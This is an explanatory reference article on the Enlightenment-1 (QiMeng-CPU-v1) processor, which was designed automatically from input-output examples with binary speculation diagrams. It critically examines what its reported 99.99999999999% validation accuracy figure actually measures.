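# What the 99.99999999999% validation accuracy of the QiMeng Enlightenment-1 processor measures

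## What is Enlightenment-1, and what accuracy was reported for it?

Enlightenment-1 is a 32-bit processor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. Engineers normally design a processor by describing its logic in a hardware description language such as Verilog. The team instead gave a computer program many examples of correct processor behaviour, and the program built a circuit to match them. The chip was manufactured and runs Linux. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* (Cheng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reported an accuracy above 99.99999999999% for the design.

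### Registers and the next-state function

A processor runs a program one instruction at a time. Between instructions, it stores everything it retains in registers, small storage cells that hold 32 bits each in Enlightenment-1. One register, the program counter, holds the memory address of the current instruction. Others hold the numbers the program is working on. Control and status registers hold settings for the operating system, such as the address to jump to when an error occurs.

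The rest of the processor is logic that computes what the registers should hold next. All of that logic amounts to one Boolean function, meaning a function whose inputs and outputs are bits. It takes in the registers, the instruction and any data arriving from memory, and it gives out the new register contents and any data leaving for memory. This is the next-state function. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CPU-v2*, write it as

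Processor: Ψ × Φ → Ψ

where Ψ is the set of possible states (all strings of k bits) and Φ is the set of possible instructions (all strings of m bits). To run a program is to apply the function again and again, each time to the state that the previous step produced.

For example, the RISC-V instruction `add x3, x1, x2` puts the sum of registers x1 and x2 into register x3. It is stored in memory as the 32-bit word 00000000001000001000000110110011. If x1 holds 5, x2 holds 7 and the program counter holds 1000, the correct next state has 12 in x3 and 1004 in the program counter, because each instruction takes up four bytes. Every other register must keep its old value, so a design that added correctly but also changed x9 would be a broken processor.

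An input-output example pairs a setting of all the input bits with the correct output. The correct output comes from an oracle, which for Enlightenment-1 could be a software simulator or an existing processor with the same instruction set.

The function has about 1,800 input bits and 1,826 output bits. The papers differ on the exact input count. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (Cheng, Jin and colleagues, 2023) gives 1,798, while the 2024 paper gives 1,789 in the text and 1798 as an exponent in the same sentence, so one of the two is probably a typo. The 31 general registers that a RISC-V program can change account for 992 input bits, and the program counter, the instruction and one incoming data word add 96 more. By this reference's own calculation, that leaves about 700 input bits for the control and status registers and other signals.

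The circuit has about 1,800 input bits, which allow roughly 10^540 different inputs. Nobody can test them all, so the designers had to judge the circuit on a sample.

### What RISC-V 32IA includes

An instruction set is the list of instructions that a processor accepts, with the exact effect of each one. Two processors with different circuits can run the same program if they use the same instruction set. RISC-V is an open instruction set that anyone may implement. It is modular, with a small compulsory base and optional extensions. *QiMeng* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 100 of these extensions.

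Enlightenment-1 implements the variant its designers call RISC-V 32IA. The 32 is the register width in bits. The I stands for the base set of about 40 integer instructions, which add, subtract, shift and compare numbers, combine them bit by bit, move them to and from memory, and jump to other parts of the program. The A stands for atomic instructions, which read and change a memory location in one indivisible step so that two programs cannot accidentally claim the same resource.

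The name contains no M, the letter for multiplication and division, and no F or D, the letters for floating-point arithmetic. To multiply on such a processor, a program calls a software routine made of shifts and additions. The accuracy figure therefore does not cover multipliers, dividers or floating-point units, which are among the harder parts of a processor to get right.

### From tape-out to QiMeng-CPU-v1

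The team sent the finished design to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out, in December 2021. In the first paper, a June 2023 preprint, Cheng and colleagues (2023) called the processor "CPU-AI". The name Enlightenment-1 comes from the peer-reviewed version, published in August 2024 in the proceedings of IJCAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence.

By 2025 the laboratory had grouped its work on automated chip design under the name QiMeng, a Chinese word for a beginner's first instruction, and renamed Enlightenment-1 as QiMeng-CPU-v1. Its successor, QiMeng-CPU-v2, can execute several instructions per clock cycle, and Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that it is about 380 times as fast as the first processor.

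The researchers designed Enlightenment-1 with a search procedure, not a language model. The procedure, which they call AI, grows a graph of tests on single input bits until the graph agrees with the examples. The QiMeng plan centres on a specialised language model, the Large Processor Chip Model, so the renaming has caused some confusion about how the processor was designed. Tom's Hardware, in the full headline of *China claims to have developed the world's first AI-designed processor*, credits a language model with turning performance requests into a processor architecture. Zhang, Wen and colleagues confirm that both QiMeng processors were designed without the Large Processor Chip Model, which the laboratory has yet to complete. Cheng and colleagues (2024) considered language models for the task but rejected them because a single input-output example already filled 2,000 tokens, the units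 of text that such a model reads.

### The core and the rest of the chip

The program ran for less than five hours on a cluster of 68 servers, each with two Intel Xeon processors. It produced a circuit of 4,272,680 logic gates, which are elementary circuits that compute functions such as AND or OR on a few bits. The largest automatically generated circuits in the team's comparison had about 2,500 gates.

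The manufactured chip uses 65-nanometre technology, which was already old in 2021, and runs at 300 MHz. It completes about 16,000 iterations a second on Dhrystone, a small benchmark program from 1984. This is close to the speed of the Intel 80486SX, a processor from 1991.

The published count of 4.27 million gates is too high for the finished core. The core's combinational logic, meaning everything except the registers, covers 264,477 square micrometres. That would leave about 0.06 square micrometres per gate (a calculation made for this reference), but even a simple gate at 65 nanometres takes up one or two. The finished core therefore has room for perhaps 200,000 gates. The most likely explanation is that the published count describes the method's raw output, before commercial design software removed the redundant logic. If so, the circuit on the silicon is about as large as one would expect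 for a plain 32-bit processor.

The program generated only the processor core. The layout that Cheng and colleagues (2023) published has three other major components: a phase-locked loop that generates the clock signal, an Ethernet controller for the network connection, and a controller for SD memory cards. The five hours cover only the core, not the rest of the chip or any of the back-end work. In the back-end work, the team used commercial tools to turn the generated Verilog into a netlist (a list of gates and their connections), then used scripts to turn the netlist into a physical layout. Before tape-out, the team checked the netlist on FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure to imitate a new design.

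According to the Institute of Computing Technology's *Breakthroughs in the State Key Laboratory of Processors* (2024), the team designed the processor "without human intervention". That is fair for the step from examples to logic, but people still chose the instruction set, the registers that make up the state, the oracle, the sources of examples and the algorithm's settings. The claim of a thousandfold shorter design cycle is also limited, because it compares five hours of elapsed time on the cluster with about 5,000 hours of human labour on a hand-designed core that has the same register behaviour. The cluster run took up to 340 server-hours (again a calculation made for this reference).

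### The accuracy figure as an error rate

Cheng and colleagues (2024) state that the training took under five hours "to achieve the accuracy of > 99.99999999999% for validation tests". That figure has thirteen nines, so the claimed error rate is below 10^-13, or fewer than one wrong answer in ten trillion.

A processor that finished one instruction per clock cycle at 300 MHz would execute ten trillion instructions in a little over nine hours (a calculation made for this reference). If inputs in daily use resembled those in the tests, a chip whose error rate was exactly at the limit would make about one mistake in that time.

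An error rate is the probability that the circuit disagrees with the oracle on an input drawn from some stated distribution, so it can change completely when the distribution changes. For example, a circuit that always fails on one rare instruction will have a high error rate on tests that use the instruction often and an error rate close to zero on tests that hardly ever use it. Cheng and colleagues (2023) formally define the problem as finding a function that agrees with the oracle on a fraction 1 − ε of the whole input space, which has about 10^540 settings. The reported figure is "for validation tests", which are a different and far smaller collection.

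The wording has also changed over the years. The preprint reports "almost 100% validation accuracy", gives the thirteen nines as an example, and makes a comparison to Intel, whose testing of the Pentium 4 is the source of the number. *Fully automated processor chip design* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports over 99.99999999999% accuracy and does not mention validation tests. The most recent version, in *Data-Driven Automated Processor Design* (Guan, Cheng and colleagues), is "up to 99.9999999999999%", which has two more nines and would mean an error rate of 10^-15. "Up to" also makes the figure a maximum, whereas "over" made it a minimum. The extra nines probably don't come from a new measurement, because the longer number already appears once in the 2024 paper. It is treated there as equal to 10^-13, a mistake that would result from counting only the nines after the decimal point.

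### Ways of checking a processor

Random testing produces a percentage of correct answers. Engineers generate random inputs, usually within limits that keep them meaningful, feed them to both the new design and the oracle, and compare the outputs. Each disagreement exposes an error, and a long run of agreement is statistical evidence that errors are rare among inputs of that kind.

Processor designers rarely rely on the number of tests alone. They also measure coverage by recording which conditions on a prepared list the tests have exercised, such as a backward jump or an error in the middle of an atomic instruction. A condition that no test has reached shows up as a gap, even if billions of tests have passed.

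Formal verification uses a proof instead of a sample of inputs. Software either proves that the design meets a written specification for every input within the proof's scope or finds an input for which the design fails. When the specification is another circuit and the goal is to prove that both circuits compute the same function, this is called equivalence checking.

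## How does the method build a circuit from examples?

The designers of Enlightenment-1 took their method's main data structure, the binary decision diagram, from equivalence checking. A program can check whether two circuits are equivalent by writing the function of each as a diagram in a standard form and comparing the diagrams. The designers changed this form so that it can also represent a function with unknown parts, which their program fills in from examples.

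### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph that represents a Boolean function exactly. Each node tests one input bit and has two branches, one for 0 and one for 1. Following the branch that matches each tested bit, from the top node down, leads to a leaf that holds the output.

In *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, Bryant starts from the truth table of a three-bit function f that equals 1 when x3 is 1 and at least one of x1 and x2 is 1. He draws the table as a full tree that tests x1, x2 and x3 on every path, with seven tests and eight leaves. He then shrinks the tree with three rules, which merge equal leaves, merge nodes that test the same bit and lead to the same places, and delete any test whose two exits lead to the same place. Three tests remain. If x1 is 1, the path goes straight to the test on x3. If x1 is 0, it goes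 to the test on x2, then to the leaf 0 if x2 is 0 or to the same test on x3 if x2 is 1.

A finished BDD is easy to turn into hardware because each test becomes a selector, a small group of gates that passes on one of two signals depending on a third.

The size of a BDD can depend heavily on the order of its tests. One of Bryant's examples is the function (a1 AND b1) OR (a2 AND b2) OR (a3 AND b3). A BDD that tests each a next to its own b needs 6 tests, while one that tests all the a's first needs 14. With 32 pairs, the counts would be 64 and about 8.6 billion (a calculation made for this reference).

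For multiplication, no variable order keeps the graph small. Bryant gives 40,563,945 nodes for a 16-bit multiplier and a growth factor of 2.86 for each further bit, which would mean roughly 800 trillion nodes at 32 bits (again a calculation made for this reference). Enlightenment-1 has no multiplier, and the method would probably have failed on one. Bryant explains in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* that a BDD is exponentially large in the worst case, though many functions that engineers use have a reasonably small one. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* therefore overstates the benefit when it credits BDDs with reducing the description of general Boolean functions from exponential to polynomial size.

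### Binary speculation diagrams

Ordinary BDD software needs a complete description of the function, such as Verilog code. The method behind Enlightenment-1 works only from an oracle that gives the correct output for one input at a time. It therefore uses a new structure, the binary speculation diagram (BSD), which is a BDD with a guessed constant, 0 or 1, in place of each part that the program has not yet worked out.

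To improve a guess, the program uses Boole's expansion, which holds for every Boolean function F and every input bit x:

F = (not x) · F(x=0) + x · F(x=1)

Here · means AND and + means OR. F(x=0) is the function that remains after fixing x at 0, and F(x=1) is the function that remains after fixing x at 1. In the graph, the program replaces the guessed node with a test on x and puts a new guessed node below each exit. Each new node has one fewer input bit.

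For example, the function f from above equals 1 for three of its eight inputs, so the best constant guess is 0, which is correct for five inputs. Testing x3 raises the number of correct guesses to seven. When x3 is 0, f is always 0. When x3 is 1, f is 1 in three cases out of four, so the program guesses 1. Testing x1 instead would leave the number of correct guesses at five, so x3 is the better choice.

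The program next expands the remaining guess on x1. The score stays at seven because one case is still wrong, but the error is now below the exit for x1 = 0. A test on x2 removes it. The finished graph has three tests and no guesses, so it is an ordinary BDD. An expansion can therefore be necessary even when it doesn't immediately improve accuracy.

### The loop

The descriptions in the 2023 preprint by Cheng and colleagues and in the 2024 paper differ slightly in their order of steps, but they amount to the following procedure:

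1. Start with one guessed constant for each output bit.
2. Pick a guessed node and form a cluster from it and other guessed nodes with similar functions.
3. Estimate from samples which input bit would raise the cluster's accuracy most.
4. Expand every node in the cluster on that bit.
5. Draw examples for the new nodes. If a node's output is 0 every time, or 1 every time, make it a final constant. If two nodes agree on every example, merge them.
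6. Run the test cases on the whole circuit. If any fail, draw more examples from the test cases and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

An unfinished node holds whichever value is more common among its samples, so that value may be wrong a quarter or even half of the time. A node becomes a final constant only when its value matches every sample. The program then stops expanding it unless a later test exposes an error.

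Zhang and colleagues instead describe the starting point as a randomly generated BSD. The difference probably matters little, because later expansions replace the initial guesses.

The loop designs only combinational logic, whose outputs depend solely on the current inputs, so it cannot create registers. Cheng and colleagues note in the paper on QiMeng-CPU-v2 that this restricts the BSD method to single-cycle processors without hidden internal state. The team did once use the method to produce a pipelined design, in which the processor starts one instruction before it has finished the last. For that experiment, they added the internal state of an existing two-stage pipeline to the inputs and outputs in the examples. The resulting design ran at 600 MHz, twice the speed of the manufactured chip, but people had supplied both the idea of the pipeline and its registers.

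### Boolean distance

Clustering saves work because nodes with similar functions often need the same parts below them. If the program expands these nodes on the same bits in the same order, identical parts appear at the same level, where it can find and merge them. The shared parts may never appear at the same level if the order differs between nodes.

To measure the similarity of two functions f and g, the team defined their Boolean distance:

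Dist(f, g) = C(f) + C(g) − C(f, g)

C(f) is the size of a circuit for f, which the team counts in BSD nodes, and C(f, g) is the size of one circuit that computes both f and g. The result is the number of nodes the two functions can share. The name is misleading because a larger "distance" means the functions are more alike.

The program does not yet have the finished circuits that the definition seems to require, so it estimates each size by growing a rough BSD of a few layers. For every unfinished leaf, it adds the leaf's entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when all the samples have the same output and 1 when the outputs split evenly. The estimate becomes exact if the program grows the BSD all the way to the true function.

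### Building an 8-bit adder

Both papers illustrate the method with a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Its inputs are the bits a7 to a0 and b7 to b0, highest bit first, and its output is the nine-bit sum c8 to c0. The BSD begins as nine guessed constants.

The program first picks the output c8, which equals 1 when the sum is 256 or more, and looks for another output to group with it. Cheng and colleagues give a size of 23 nodes for c8 alone, 43 for c7 alone and 46 for the two together, so the distance is 23 + 43 − 46 = 20. For c8 and c4, the distance is 23 + 25 − 37 = 11. No pair of outputs has a larger distance than c8 and c7, so the program groups them into a cluster.

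The two outputs share 20 nodes because both depend on the carry from the lower seven bits, and a BDD for that carry has exactly 20 nodes (calculated for this reference).

To choose an input bit, the program draws 400 examples for each candidate, counts how many outputs change when it expands the function on that bit, and picks the bit with the most changes. It picks a7, with 155 changes out of 400. In the next layer it picks b7, also with 155.

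An exact count over all 65,536 inputs, made for this reference, gives the accuracy for c8 after each test. The initial guess of 0 is right for 50.2% of inputs. Testing a7 raises the accuracy to 75.0%, and then testing b7 raises it to 75.2%. The second test adds little accuracy, but the two results together determine c8 for half of all inputs. If a7 and b7 are both 0, the sum cannot reach 256, and if both are 1, it must. c8 is still undetermined for the inputs where a7 and b7 differ.

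The two outputs now have four nodes each, one for each combination of a7 and b7. The program draws 10,000 examples per node and merges nodes whose values always match. Two of the eight nodes are constants. Of the other six, four equal the carry from the lower seven bits and two equal its opposite, so two unfinished nodes are left.

Both papers mistakenly list c8 and c7 as equal when exactly one of a7 and b7 is 1. In those cases the two outputs are always opposites. Comparing them on 10,000 examples would have exposed the error, so it is probably in the write-up and not in the program. The error doesn't change the number of remaining nodes, which is two.

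The two remaining nodes are guesses, so the circuit still fails its tests and the loop continues. The finished adder has 139 nodes. According to Cheng and colleagues, it would have had about 65,536 (2^16) nodes without clustering and merging and with a random order of tests.

That baseline overstates the method's advantage, because it is the size of a full tree and ordinary BDD software merges nodes too. Bryant reports 31 nodes for a 4-bit adder and 571 for a 64-bit one when all the outputs share a single graph. The graph grows by nine nodes per bit, so an 8-bit adder should need 67 (calculated for this reference). The learned adder has 139, about twice as many, probably because outputs in different clusters cannot share their carry logic. That is still a good result for a program that was given only examples.

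### Settings for the processor

For Enlightenment-1, the team allowed at most 10 clusters per output bit and a maximum BSD width of 10,000, which presumably means 10,000 nodes on one level. The program could draw up to 1,000,000 samples per node to decide whether nodes were equal. The first two limits keep the graph small enough to build, and the third caps sampling time.

Cheng and colleagues report that the resulting BSD has about a million nodes. One part of the circuit, which served a single output bit in one cluster, had 33,224 gates. The program produced Verilog by traversing the graph and writing out every node.

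A simple selector takes about four gates (two ANDs, an OR and a NOT). A million selectors would take about four million gates, close to the published 4,272,680. This is evidence that the published count is for the raw graph rather than the finished core.

### Two places where sampling replaces proof

The program uses sampling for four purposes. If it misjudges a Boolean distance or picks a poor input bit, the graph gets larger than necessary, but the circuit can still compute the right function. Errors in the other two can make the circuit wrong.

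If every sample at a node gives 0, the program treats the node as a constant 0 for all inputs. Suppose the node's true function is "registers x1 and x2 hold the same number", which a processor needs for the instruction that jumps if two registers are equal. Two random 32-bit numbers match about once in 4.3 billion draws. There is therefore a 99.98% chance (calculated for this reference) that a million random samples would all give 0, in which case the finished processor would never take the jump. Examples from real programs, where equal registers are common, should prevent this particular error, but they offer less protection for conditions that are also rare in real programs.

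The program can wrongly declare two nodes equal. The functions "x1 is less than x2" and "x1 is at most x2" differ only when the two registers are equal, so a million random samples would probably not separate them, and the program would build one circuit for both. Ordinary BDD software avoids this error because it has the complete graph of each function. As Bryant explains, two functions with the same order of tests are equal if and only if their reduced graphs are identical. The BSD program has to decide whether two nodes are equal before it has built their graphs, and it saves work by not building the second one.

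Both decisions are riskier than the adder example suggests. Once a7 and b7 are fixed, only 14 input bits are free, so 10,000 random samples cover almost half of the 16,384 possible inputs. A processor node that comes after 100 tests still has nearly 1,700 free bits and more than 10^500 possible inputs, so a million samples cover practically none of them. (Both comparisons were calculated for this reference.) The team addresses this with a theorem that bounds the merging error in terms of the number of samples.

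### Inspecting and repairing a BSD

When a test fails, an engineer or a program can trace the failing input through the graph. The input follows one path to one leaf for each output bit, so the search for the error is short. Zhang and colleagues describe the repair as expanding the faulty node. Inputs that never reach that node keep their old outputs.

A false constant is easy to repair in this way, but a false merge takes more work. If two different functions share one node, a further test on an untested bit applies to both and cannot make them differ. The program has to split the node before it can correct either function.

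Each part of a BSD is also an exact logical formula, so *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* recommends checking and debugging it with SAT solvers, which are programs that search for an input that makes a formula true. Checking still requires something to compare the formula with, and input-output examples alone don't fully specify what the circuit should do.

The team also looked for familiar structures in the finished graph. The upper layers form a control unit, which includes the instruction decoder, and the lower layers form an arithmetic unit. Cheng and colleagues call this a discovery of the von Neumann architecture, the standard computer design with a control unit, an arithmetic unit and a memory. A more modest explanation is that the instruction bits determine what almost every output should be, so a rule that picks the most informative bits will tend to test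 the instruction bits first. The team had also already separated registers from logic when it posed the problem.

### Why other learning methods failed

The team tried other learning methods in place of BSD expansion, but none produced a working processor. Neural networks could fit the examples approximately, but their error rate stayed far above 10^-13 even on the training data. They lost more accuracy when the team converted their numerical weights into logic gates. A neural network is also hard to repair, because training it on one failed example changes weights that affect its outputs for many other inputs.

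Decision trees test one bit at a time, as a BSD does, but they failed because they never merge branches. For the highest carry bit of a 32-bit adder, a BDD needs 95 tests, while a tree that tests the bits in the same order needs more than 10 billion (calculated for this reference). The method would therefore be infeasible without merging, although merging is also one of the two steps that can introduce errors.

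Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, had no sensible circuit to start from. Almost every circuit it tried was wrong, so it hardly ever received a reward. The 2024 paper gives no detailed results for these trials, which makes it difficult to judge how much effort went into each alternative. It does list the sizes of circuits from earlier work:

| Method | Circuit | Logic gates |
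|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Adder | 118 |
| Decision trees | Circuit modules | 186 |
| Language model with human engineers | 8-bit processor | 999 |
| Ensemble learning (several models combined) | Circuit modules | about 2,500 |
| BSD expansion | Enlightenment-1 | 4,272,680 |

Gate counts are a poor way to compare what these methods can do. The reinforcement-learning project aimed to improve adders, where a low count is an advantage, and the figure for Enlightenment-1 is probably the raw count. A better comparison uses the same circuits for every method. The team reports that BSD expansion correctly designed all the benchmark circuits that the best earlier methods had solved. These circuits came from a contest at the chip-design conference ICCAD and from the open-source collection OpenCores.

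## Where does the figure come from, and what was counted?

The designers of Enlightenment-1 took the number 99.99999999999% from Intel's testing of the Pentium 4, a processor that went on sale in November 2000. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* gives the reasoning in one sentence. Intel ran one billion tests of 10,000 instructions each, so a processor's accuracy should be above 99.99999999999%. Written out, the calculation is:

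10^9 tests × 10^4 instructions = 10^13 instructions

1 − 1/10^13 = 99.99999999999%

The multiplication is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The number of tests shows how extensively Intel looked for errors. Calculating an accuracy also requires the number of errors those tests found, and the test count is a requirement only if someone at Intel decided that this many tests was enough.

### Intel's billion tests

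Both the 2023 preprint and the 2024 paper cite *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor*, a 2001 conference paper by Bob Bentley, who managed Intel's testing of processor designs before manufacture. Bentley describes tests on a software model of the chip, which ran on several thousand computers. By tape-out, the team had simulated 2.384 × 10^11 clock cycles. Bentley compares this to about two minutes on a 1 GHz processor, though it is closer to four (calculated for this reference).

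The paper mentions a suite of more than 12,000 tests. It does not mention a billion tests, tests of 10,000 instructions or a required accuracy. To judge whether the design was ready for tape-out, the team looked at the number of cycles run, the conditions covered, the bugs found and a long list of other criteria that it had drawn up more than a year in advance.

Intel couldn't have run the billion tests on this model. The full-chip version ran at only 3 to 5 cycles a second on a Pentium III machine, and the whole pool of computers ran 5 to 6 billion cycles a week. At one instruction per cycle, 10^13 instructions would have taken about 35 years (also calculated for this reference).

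The billion tests come from another article, which Bentley wrote with his colleague Rand Gray for the company's technical journal. It has nearly the same title as the conference paper and repeats much of it, so the designers of Enlightenment-1 probably cited the wrong one. According to the article (Intel, 2001), engineers ran one billion tests of 10,000 instructions each in about eight weeks, on finished chips, for every revision that needed approval for production. AnandTech's *Intel’s System Validation Labs* also gives a figure of about one billion tests for each processor and chipset. The 2024 paper cites a later talk, *Validating a Modern Microprocessor* (Bentley, 2005), whose abstract mentions neither a number of tests nor an accuracy.

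Intel's tests worked as follows:

1. A program called Pipe-X generated a random sequence of instructions.
2. A software simulator of the instruction set ran the sequence and recorded what the memory should contain at the end.
3. The real chip ran the same sequence.
4. The engineers compared the chip's memory with the recording. Any difference counted as a failure, and so did a chip that stopped responding.

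Each test therefore ended in one comparison, after 10,000 instructions. If an instruction gave a wrong result and a later one overwrote it, the test could still pass. Intel designed Pipe-X to reduce this risk by copying as much of the processor's state as possible into memory. Even so, the tests executed 10^13 instructions without checking each result separately.

The chip also failed some of these tests. According to Intel, Pipe-X found more bugs than any other test program the company's system validation team ran on the finished chip. The engineers investigated every failure. They ran the tests to find bugs, not to estimate how often the chip made mistakes.

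The number of tests depended heavily on the available tools. By early 2001, Intel had run about 10 billion random tests on the Pentium 4, but only about 10 million on all versions of the Pentium II and Pentium III combined. Pipe-X was 100 times as fast as the earlier programs. If test counts set the required accuracy, the Pentium 4 would have needed fourteen nines and the Pentium III only eleven, assuming tests of equal length (calculated for this reference), but Intel surely didn't want the Pentium III to be a thousand times less reliable.

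Intel also did not treat an error rate of 10^-13 as good enough. Bentley describes a multiplication bug that random numbers would trigger about once in 5 × 10^20 attempts, and regards it as serious enough to have risked a recall. The Chinese team therefore inferred the figure of thirteen nines themselves from Intel's test count.

### How many nines?

The figure also varies between publications, and sometimes within one:

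| Publication | What the figure describes | Figure as printed | Nines | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 2023 preprint | Pentium 4 | over 99.99999999999 (no percent sign) | 13 | 10^-13 |
| Same | Their own result, "as Intel" | > 99.99999999999% | 13 | 10^-13 |
| Same | Goal for unseen examples | > 99.999999999% | 11 | 10^-11 |
| *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples*, 2024 | Pentium 4 | over 99.99999999999% | 13 | 10^-13 |
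| Same | Goal in the problem statement | 99.9999999999999% | 15 | 10^-15 (printed as 10^-13) |
| Same | Result for Enlightenment-1 | > 99.99999999999% | 13 | 10^-13 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2025 paper on QiMeng-CPU-v2 | Human-designed processors | > 99.999999999% | 11 | 10^-11 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 overview of QiMeng | Pentium 4 | 99.9999999999 (no percent sign) | 12 | 10^-12 |
| *Fully automated processor chip design*, 2025 | Result for Enlightenment-1 | over 99.99999999999% | 13 | 10^-13 |
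| *Data-Driven Automated Processor Design*, the most recent version | Result for Enlightenment-1 | up to 99.9999999999999% | 15 | 10^-15 |

An error rate of 10^-11 is 10,000 times as high as one of 10^-15. The difference is more likely to come from typing errors than from new measurements, because even the Pentium 4 figure varies between eleven and thirteen nines, and Intel's test count didn't change.

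The missing percent signs are probably typing errors too. The number of nines is still a poor basis for fine comparisons, such as judging whether the processor improved between 2023 and 2025. The chip went to the manufacturer in 2021, so its logic can't have changed since then.

The 2025 overview of QiMeng gives no figure for Enlightenment-1. Zhang and colleagues write only that its accuracy "progressively converges to 100%" as the program finds and repairs errors in a simulator.

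### Target, stopping rule and result

The designers use the figure in three ways. When they define the problem, they set a target error rate of about 10^-13 for the circuit. They also base a stopping rule on the figure, under which the program keeps testing and repairing the circuit until it passes "a sufficient number of tests (e.g., one billion tests)". Finally, they report the figure as the result of the validation tests.

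The program stops only when the circuit passes all its tests, so the final pass rate is always 100%, even for a bad circuit with easy tests. The thirteen nines therefore can't be a measured share of correct answers in the final round. At most they express the size of the test set. By the same reasoning as for the Pentium 4, a circuit that passes 10^13 checks without a failure has an accuracy "over" 1 − 1/10^13.

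The stopping rule doesn't specify how long each test is. If each of the billion tests was a program of 10,000 instructions, as at Intel, the total is 10^13 instructions. If each was a single input-output example, the total is only 10^9 examples, which would correspond to nine nines.

The reported time also seems too short for the team to have run 10^13 instructions. The manufactured chip would need more than nine hours to run that many, while the whole training took less than five. To fit the tests into five hours, the 68 servers together would have had to simulate about 560 million instructions a second, nearly twice the speed of the chip (calculated for this reference). This may not be impossible, because software can evaluate hundreds of independent inputs at once, but it would have left little computing time for building the circuit.

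The team could have run the tests later, on the FPGAs it used to check the netlist. At an assumed 100 million instructions a second, a single FPGA would finish 10^13 instructions in about 28 hours (also calculated for this reference). The team hasn't published how many instructions it ran on the FPGAs or for how long.

The result therefore has two plausible explanations. The team may have run about 10^13 checks, perhaps partly on FPGAs, and found no errors in the final design. Or it may have run fewer tests and used Intel's number as shorthand for "accurate enough to pass verification". The words "as Intel" in the preprint and the lack of any test count slightly favour the second explanation.

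The team reported its testing of the successor, QiMeng-CPU-v2, more clearly, with a count, a unit and a rough description of the tests. Cheng and colleagues state that the processor worked correctly on more than 10^12 instructions from real programs, including Linux and the SPEC CPU benchmarks. That count is a tenth of the number of instructions behind the thirteen nines.

### Where the examples came from

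Cheng and colleagues disclose more about their training examples than about their validation tests. They took both kinds of training examples from the normal verification of processors. One kind pairs random inputs with correct outputs from the oracle. They mention QEMU, a widely used open-source emulator, as a simulator that could serve as the oracle, but they don't say whether they used a simulator or an existing processor for the final design.

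The other examples come from existing programs, together with their inputs and outputs. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* mentions the SPEC CPU benchmarks and collections of high-quality test cases as typical sources. Engineers often write such test cases to exercise particular features or reproduce old bugs, so the training examples would reflect some of what human designers know about where processors go wrong. Choosing examples this way is sensible, but it weakens the claim that the design needed no human effort.

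Accuracy here means agreement with the oracle, even where the oracle is wrong. If the simulator had a bug, the program would learn it, and the circuit would still agree with the oracle perfectly. An established simulator or processor probably executes all common instructions correctly, so this matters most for rarely used features.

The 2024 paper is inconsistent about the number of training examples. Its results give fewer than 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, but its problem statement gives roughly 10^40 as an example of a "small number" of examples. The 10^40 figure can't describe the training, because drawing that many examples would take more than 10^21 years, even at a billion a second on each of the 68 servers. Drawing 2^40 examples in five hours works out to about 900,000 a second per server (both calculated for this reference).

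The limit of 2^40 also fits the program's settings. About a million nodes with at most a million samples each gives a maximum of about 10^12 samples, just under 2^40. The team may therefore have calculated the published number from these settings as an upper limit, and the actual number of examples could be much lower.

Each example has about 3,600 bits, so a full set of 2^40 would take up roughly 500 terabytes (calculated for this reference). The program probably drew most of its examples as needed and didn't store them.

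### What the team has not disclosed

The published papers lack five pieces of information that a reader would need to interpret the accuracy figure:

- The number of validation tests. Without it, nobody can check whether the tests were numerous enough to support thirteen nines.
- The distribution of the tests. The team names random inputs and existing programs as sources, but not the share of each or the limits on the random inputs. A billion repetitions of similar loops would reveal much less than a billion varied tests.
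- The separation between training and validation. It is unclear whether the program had already learned from the tests that it later passed.
- The failures. The papers don't report how many tests failed during development, which instructions were involved or how many repairs the program made.
- A confidence interval, meaning a range of error rates that would be compatible with the test results.

Keeping the repair tests separate from the evaluation tests matters because the program takes the examples for its repairs from the test cases. Engineers do much the same when they fix a bug and rerun the failed test, but a repaired circuit will naturally do well on the tests that guided the repair. To estimate how the circuit handles new inputs, the team would need to run a fresh set of tests after the last repair and report any failures instead of using them for another round.

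Some of the program's checks did use new examples. Cheng and colleagues require each finished part of the graph to be correct on all the examples already given and almost always correct on newly drawn ones. This helps guard against simple memorisation, but it applies to single nodes during construction, with at most a million samples each, and doesn't replace an independent test of the whole processor.

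A record of failures would also help, because it would show when the program made its last repair. The final pass rate would be 100% whether that repair came early or late, but an early repair followed by trillions of varied, successful tests would be much better evidence that the circuit is correct. An error found shortly before the program stopped suggests that others remain.

### Output bits, steps and whole tests

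It is also unclear what the team counted as one correct answer. Each step of the processor produces 1,826 output bits. The team could have counted every bit separately, counted a step as correct only if all its bits were correct, or counted a whole test program as one pass or failure.

The comparison with the Pentium 4 suggests that steps were counted, because it divides 1 by the number of instructions. The formal definition suggests the same, since it compares the circuit's complete output with the oracle's.

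Other passages suggest that the count was of single bits. The 2024 paper gives the total number of possible input-output examples as 1826 × 2^1798, which is the number of output bits times the number of possible inputs. An "example" here must therefore be one input with one output bit. The same sentence then gives the number of training examples, so the 2^40 may also be a count of single bits. If so, the training set would correspond to only about 600 million complete steps (calculated for this reference).

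The program's internal measure of accuracy is also based on bits. Cheng and colleagues estimate it from the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings of bits differ. In the 2024 paper, the accuracy of a graph is the average accuracy of its guessed nodes, each of which stands for a function with a single output bit. If the team also used this measure for the final validation, the thirteen nines would apply to bits.

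The following table shows what an error rate of exactly 10^-13 would mean for each unit. The times assume that the chip completes one instruction per clock cycle at 300 MHz and that its inputs resemble the test inputs. All values were calculated for this reference.

| What counts as one answer | Highest rate of wrong steps | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|
| One output bit | 1 in 5.5 billion | 18 seconds |
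| One complete step | 1 in 10 trillion | 9 hours |
| One test of 10,000 instructions | about 1 in 10^17 | about 11 years |

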